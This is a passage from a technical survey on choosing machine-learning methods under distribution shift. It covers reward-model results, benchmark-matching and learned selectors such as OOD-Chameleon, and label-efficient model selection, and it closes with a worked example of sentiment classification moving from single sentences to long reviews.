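| Qwen, 8B | Standard | 72.7 | 67.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen, 8B | ANCHOR | 76.1 | 72.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, 8B | SEAM | 64.2 | 73.2 | 67.6 |

Averaged over three seeds, ANCHOR raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.5 points on UltraFeedback and lowered it by 2.6 on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. It raised Llama's accuracy on both. Many of the reported standard deviations are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is odd for separate experiments, so they are not a reliable measure of the uncertainty. But Qwen's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful was also low with a much stronger penalty (54.3%) and with a penalty on its middle layers (55.4%), so the drop isn't specific to one setting.

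ANCHOR is still a reasonable choice on average. Across all the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, it beat standard training on 17 of 24 combinations of model and train–test pair. ID accuracy did not predict the other seven results, because ANCHOR matched or beat standard training on every ID test.

The datasets differ in several ways, including the length of preferred answers, which average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3, 275 in UltraFeedback and only 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Length might explain why a better fit to HelpSteer3 helped Qwen on one test set and not the other, but Llama improved on both, which suggests that length isn't the whole reason. Le and colleagues also trained Qwen with two other methods, one of which used the original preference labels. Across the five versions of Qwen, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful mostly fell as accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose, from 67.6% for the version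 least accurate on HelpSteer3 to 58.4% for the most accurate. Accuracy on UltraFeedback showed no such decline among the four versions most accurate on HelpSteer3.

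## Choosing a method for a particular task

ANCHOR was a reasonable choice for reward models on average, but a developer with a single task needs to know which method will work on that task. There are four main ways to choose. The developer can take the method with the best average over many benchmarks, take the one that did best on the most similar benchmark, predict the best one from properties of the training data, or test the candidates on labelled data from the target, the source on which the model will be used. Taking the best average requires no work on the task itself. Labelling target data takes the most effort, but it lets the developer measure directly how well each method works on the target.

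### Copying the winner on the most similar benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method using K, their measure of how much a shortcut adds to a task's difficulty. The developer computes K for the new dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the closest K, and uses the method that did best on that benchmark.

They tried this rule on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, MetaShift contains cats and dogs photographed indoors or outdoors, and Dollar Street contains household objects from different parts of the world. The table compares the rule with choosing the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, which was GroupDRO, or over only the valid ones, which was resampling. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

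| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Winner on the closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 | MetaShift |
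| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 | NICO++ |

The closest-benchmark rule was best or tied for best in five of the eight cases. Its clearest success was on Waterbirds, where it raised accuracy from GroupDRO's 84.79% to 86.68%. This was also the easiest case, because Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with different backgrounds. Few developers will find a benchmark so close to their own task. In the other four successes, the rule tied once and led by less than half a point three times.

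On MetaShift, by contrast, the rule scored 72.31% and resampling scored 80.00%. The rule may have done worse because the closest valid benchmark was not very close, with a K of 0.80 compared with 0.18 for MetaShift, although CelebA was even further from its closest benchmark and the rule worked there.

Averaged over the eight datasets, the closest-benchmark rule scored 71.8%, resampling 72.3% and GroupDRO 71.5%. Without MetaShift, the rule would be half a point ahead of resampling. The comparison also slightly favours the two averages, which seem to include results from the dataset under test. On this evidence, resampling is about as good a choice as the winner on the closest benchmark, and it doesn't require computing K.

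The rule also cannot be used for many tasks. Computing K requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and K values from image models cannot be compared with those from language models. Bell and colleagues had to leave out CivilComments, their only valid language benchmark, because they had no other language benchmark to match it with.

### A dataset of datasets

A handful of benchmarks can't cover every combination of shifts. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) therefore created hundreds of small datasets, recorded which training method worked best on each, and trained a model, which they call a selector, to predict the best method for a new dataset.

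For images, they drew 720 datasets from CelebA, each with 200, 500 or 1,000 training photographs. They used four pairs of label and shortcut, such as a slightly open mouth (the label) and lipstick (the shortcut). For each pair and size, they used 60 different training set compositions. The test sets contained equal numbers of photographs from all four groups.

The selector receives a short description of each training set. Let n be the number of photographs, n₁₁ the number with both an open mouth and lipstick, n₁₀ the number with only an open mouth, n₀₁ the number with only lipstick, and n₀₀ the number with neither. Three of the descriptors are

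spurious correlation = (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / n

label shift = (n₁₁ + n₁₀) / n

covariate shift = (n₁₁ + n₀₁) / n

All three values are 0.5 in the balanced test sets, so the distance from 0.5 measures the strength of each shift. Suppose a training set of 1,000 photographs has 400 showing both an open mouth and lipstick, 100 showing only an open mouth, 200 showing only lipstick and 300 showing neither. Lipstick then agrees with the label in 70% of the photographs (0.7), the labels are balanced (0.5), and lipstick is slightly too common (0.6).

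To build a dataset with chosen values, Jiang and Teney solve the same equations for the group sizes. For instance, n₁₁ is n × (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1) / 2, which gives 400 again.

The other two descriptors are the size of the training set and how easily a model can detect the shortcut. Jiang and Teney estimate the second by passing the photographs through a pre-trained network. They then divide the photographs' average distance from the centre of their class by their average distance from the centre of their shortcut group. A high ratio means photographs with the same shortcut value lie close together, so the shortcut is easy to learn.

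### Five methods and a selector

The selector chooses among ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling, undersampling and logits adjustment. Oversampling repeats examples from the smaller groups. Undersampling discards examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. This removes the shortcut completely, but on Waterbirds it would keep only 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of the 4,795.

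Logits adjustment keeps all the data and changes the loss. A classifier gives each class a score, or logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The basic version of the method adds a term to each score during training:

adjusted score = score + ln(share of training examples in the class)

Suppose 10% of the people in a training set are blond. The adjustment adds −2.3 to the raw score for blond and −0.1 to the raw score for not blond, so the raw score for blond has to be 2.2 higher for the model to give the two classes equal probability. Training raises the rare class's raw scores to compensate, and the developer then uses the raw scores without the adjustment. The version in *OOD-Chameleon* requires a wider margin for smaller groups.

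Jiang and Teney ran all five methods on every dataset. They counted a method as suitable if its worst-group error, which is 100% minus worst-group accuracy, was within five points of the lowest. Several methods can therefore be suitable for the same dataset, so small chance differences between them matter less. The selector is a small neural network that scores each method's suitability, and the developer uses the highest-scoring method. Jiang and Teney trained it on 80% of the CelebA datasets and tested it on the rest.

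These are the average worst-group errors on the held-out CelebA datasets, in per cent, for classifiers built on a pre-trained ResNet18:

| Choice of method | Worst-group error |
|---|---|
| ERM every time | 57.8 |
| Logits adjustment every time | 53.1 |
| GroupDRO every time | 52.5 |
| Oversampling every time | 52.4 |
| Undersampling every time | 49.8 |
| Selector | 47.7 |
| Perfect choice for each dataset | 44.9 |

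The selector's error was 2.1 points lower than that of undersampling, the best fixed choice, and a perfect choice would have lowered it by another 2.8. But undersampling could be identified as the best fixed choice only in hindsight. Picking one method in advance, from its results on the datasets used to train the selector, gave an error of 51.3%, which is 3.6 points higher than the selector's.

All these errors are high for a two-class task, where random guessing gets about half of every group wrong. The training sets are tiny, and some of the labels, such as whether a face is oval, are hard to judge. On these datasets, choosing the right method improves accuracy on the worst group from roughly chance to slightly better than chance. The selector also helped in an easier setting, where a BERT model had already learned to detect toxic comments. The error there was 20.7% with the selector,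 compared with 22.9% for a method picked in advance.

### New datasets and the rules the selector learned

Jiang and Teney also used the selector trained on CelebA for other image datasets. They used another, trained on CivilComments, for MultiNLI, a language inference dataset in which negation words are the shortcut. OfficeHome contains photographs, artworks and clip art of everyday objects. The table again gives average worst-group errors in per cent.

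| Test datasets | Method picked in advance | Selector | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift, ResNet18 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 36.4 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 25.1 | 23.5 | 21.1 |
| OfficeHome, ResNet18 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| MultiNLI, BERT | 63.6 | 58.3 | 55.9 |

The selector learned from faces but also helped with cats, dogs and digits, so what it learned was not limited to faces. Its advantage is smaller when compared with the best single method chosen in hindsight. On MetaShift, that method was undersampling, whose error of 40.1% was 1.1 points higher than the selector's.

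To find out what the selector had learned, Jiang and Teney trained decision trees, which reach a choice through a few yes-or-no questions about the descriptors. A tree did almost as well as the network, with an error of 48.1% on the CelebA datasets. The trees suggest these rules:

| Training set | Suggested method |
|---|---|
| Mild shift | ERM or oversampling |
| Strong shift, few examples | Logits adjustment |
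| Strong shift, more examples | Undersampling or GroupDRO |

These rules make sense given how the methods work. If 2% of 200 images belong to the smallest group, undersampling leaves only four images per group, while logits adjustment keeps all 200. When the groups are already nearly balanced, the methods have little imbalance to correct.

Jiang and Teney also tried a selector that, much like the closest-benchmark rule, copies the choice from the most similar datasets in its training data. Its error was 49.3%, compared with 47.7% for the network, which had learned how the descriptors affect each method. The selector did worse even though it had hundreds of datasets to copy from.

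*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reaches a related conclusion through a theoretical comparison of DRO with robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable level of loss and then limits how quickly the loss can exceed it as the data shift. If a developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO is the better choice in theory, because the developer can use the known size as the radius. If the developer knows the direction but is very uncertain about the size, robust satisficing can be better.

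### Are the gains worth the cost?

The selector often lowers worst-group error by one to three percentage points compared with the best fixed method. Its improvement in average error across groups is even smaller. On CelebA with ResNet18, that average was 35.1% with the selector and 35.7% with a method picked in advance.

Training the selector on CelebA required running five methods on 576 datasets, or at least 2,880 training runs. Each run took little compute because it trained only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. Jiang and Teney argue that the computation is worthwhile because one selector can serve many later tasks. The selector was also accurate on training sets of 2,000 and 3,000 images after learning from sets of 1,000 or fewer, so the datasets used to train it can be small. A developer with only one task would do better to run all five methods and test them on labelled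 target data, if any exist.

The selector also requires the developer to know what the shortcut is and have it labelled, or to estimate it by looking for clusters in the training data. Using estimates instead of labels reduced the share of CelebA datasets for which the selector chose a suitable method from 75.0% to 73.2% with ResNet18 and from 78.5% to 72.0% with CLIP. Jiang and Teney's measures of shift apply only to tasks with two classes and a shortcut with two values.

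More fundamentally, the descriptors cover only the training set. The selector's target is good worst-group accuracy on a balanced test set, so it picks the same method whatever data the model will be used on. This works for shortcuts, because balancing the groups protects against many changes in their sizes. It can't help in a case like the clothing photographs, where style transfer had opposite effects on two test sets after training on the same images.

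### A selector has to generalise too

A selector learns from one collection of tasks and makes predictions about others, so it may fail on unfamiliar tasks just as an image classifier may fail on unfamiliar images. One can object that if no method is robust to every shift, there is no reason to expect a selector to be.

Jiang and Teney accept that the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a selector that works for every conceivable problem. But they argue that real shifts are not arbitrary, and conjecture that a selector can generalise to new shifts that are related to those in its training data and fall within the same range. In their slides, they limit the claim to "a certain distribution of distribution shifts". They can create as many training datasets within that range as they have the compute to run.

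The results on new datasets support this answer, but most of those datasets were made by the same procedure as the training datasets and had the same three kinds of shift. OfficeHome is the exception, because its groups were already uneven. On OfficeHome, the selector's gain was only 0.3 of a possible 3.4 points with ResNet18, but 0.9 of a possible 3.0 with CLIP. Jiang and Teney call tests on real-world shifts a crucial next step.

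Research on optimisation strengthens the objection. Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, trained selectors to choose among eight algorithms that search for the best value of a function. They used two academic benchmarks and two sets of practical problems, one on planning robot movements and the other on planning drone paths. For problems with six variables, a selector trained on one benchmark usually did no better on another than always choosing the algorithm that performed best on average in training. Selectors trained on a benchmark with one dominant algorithm mostly learned to pick that algorithm.

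When Cenikj and colleagues pooled all four benchmarks for training, every selector beat the simple average. This fits the condition in Jiang and Teney's conjecture, since the pooled training data covered the range of the test problems. But the test problems came from the same four benchmarks, so a selector might still fail on problems from a fifth benchmark.

### Using data from the target

Many developers have plenty of unlabelled data from the target, which they can use to choose between trained models, for instance by measuring how confident each model is or how often it agrees with the others. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) instead uses such data to decide which input variables a model should rely on in each new environment.

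Models chosen without target labels are often much less accurate than the best ones available. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (2026) bases the choice on agreement between models trained with different algorithms. The models it selected averaged 84.5% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the best earlier method, but choosing with target labels would have added a further 6.4 points. *ODP-Bench* tested ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels. Many ranked models well on artificial corruptions, but only two did so on DomainNet, which has six styles of image. Fewer than half worked on several test sets that differed in how researchers had collected the images.

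Choosing a model with labeled examples may take relatively few labels. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, start with the models' combined predictions as a rough guide to the right answers. They estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes, then repeatedly label the example that should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. Fewer than 25 labels were enough to find a model within one point of the best in more than half of 26 tasks, and fewer than 100 were enough in over 80%. But a developer can't tell from these figures whether a particular task is one of the harder ones, so it is safer to plan for more labels.

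The number of labels depends mainly on how close the candidates are. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, point out that only examples on which two models give different answers help to separate them. For randomly chosen examples, their formula for the variance of this comparison implies that

labels needed ≈ 4(q − g²) / g²

Here g is the difference in accuracy, and q is the share of examples that exactly one of the two models gets right. This number of labels makes the difference twice its standard error. If q is 10%, a six-point difference takes about 110 labels and a two-point difference about 1,000. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if the labelled examples are unrepresentative enough to favour the worse model, adding more of them makes the wrong choice more certain.

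In one experiment, they adjusted a classifier to each incoming batch, using the batch's own statistics and mirrored copies of its images. This worked well when the classes were mixed. When the same model received the same images grouped by class, accuracy was 22.58%, compared with 50.88% without the adjustment. Using a few labels to choose between versions of the classifier for each batch gave 51.28%, which avoided the large loss but barely improved on the unadjusted classifier. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where the adjustment helped throughout, always using it was slightly better than choosing (79.65% against 79.26%).

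### A worked example: from single sentences to long reviews

Suppose a developer has thousands of single sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and wants to classify whole reviews on a film website. This invented example follows the SST-2 and IMDb experiments of Liu and colleagues.

The developer starts by writing down how the target differs from the training data. The most obvious difference is length, which probably also explains the results on SST-2 and IMDb. The writers and the share of positive reviews may differ too. The developer needs a model that is accurate on whole reviews, so they compare OOD accuracy directly and use effective robustness only to understand the results.

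Neither the closest-benchmark rule nor the selector helps much here. No suitable language benchmark exists to match, and the problem is not a known shortcut. If the training sentences are balanced, the selector's descriptors will show no shift, because none of them measures length.

Next, the developer builds a test by drawing 1,500 reviews at random from the website and labeling them. Random selection is a sensible default, since *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) found that it estimated accuracy nearly as well as more elaborate ways of picking examples. The developer sets aside 500 for training, 500 for choosing a method and 500 for a final check.

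Two more test sets help to explain the results. One contains single sentences from other reviews on the same website, labelled by hand because a sentence from a positive review may be negative or express no opinion. Comparing results on these sentences with results on the whole reviews helps to separate the effect of length from the effect of a new source. The other contains whole reviews of other products, in case the website expands to cover them.

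The candidates should include methods aimed at length as well as general ones. The developer could add the 500 labelled reviews to the training data, or classify a review sentence by sentence and average the results. A larger model is an obvious general method to try, although larger BERT models trained on SST-2 gained little on IMDb. A current language model that reads the whole review without further training is also worth testing.

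Published averages can suggest which methods to try, but they aren't enough to choose one. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) compares three ways of fine-tuning RoBERTa on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets, including SST-2 and IMDb. A prompt-based method had an average out-of-distribution accuracy of 89.65%, two percentage points higher than standard fine-tuning. Only six of the 20 train–test pairs in that average go from single sentences to longer reviews. Liu and colleagues also found that prompt-based fine-tuning helped only with small training sets, so a developer with thousands of sentences would have to test whether it helps.

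Suppose the candidates get these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Familiar sentences | Sentences from the website | Whole film reviews | Whole reviews of other products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 92 | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| Larger model | 95 | 94 | 86 | 88 |
| Sentence by sentence | 92 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Standard training plus 500 long reviews | 92 | 90 | 91 | 84 |

With standard training, accuracy falls two points on sentences from the new source and another four on whole reviews, so length is probably a bigger problem than the change of source. The larger model has the best in-distribution accuracy and the best average over the three shifted test sets, at 89.3% compared with 88.3% for training with long reviews. But on whole film reviews it is no better than the standard model and five points worse than the model trained with long reviews.

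With 500 labelled reviews and a q of about 10%, the developer can reliably detect differences of about three points, so the five-point lead is good evidence of a real difference. The two-point gain from classifying sentence by sentence could be due to chance. An obvious next candidate is the larger model trained with the long reviews. After choosing a method, the developer tests it once on the final 500 reviews, because the best of several scores on the same test set tends to be slightly too high.

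The developer should then report the four test sets separately, and split the whole reviews by length. Even the average over a single test set can hide examples on which the apparently better model does worse, as in the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found. Separate scores also remain useful if the task changes. If the website later needs a classifier for reviews of other products, the developer can see from them that the larger model is the best of the four candidates.
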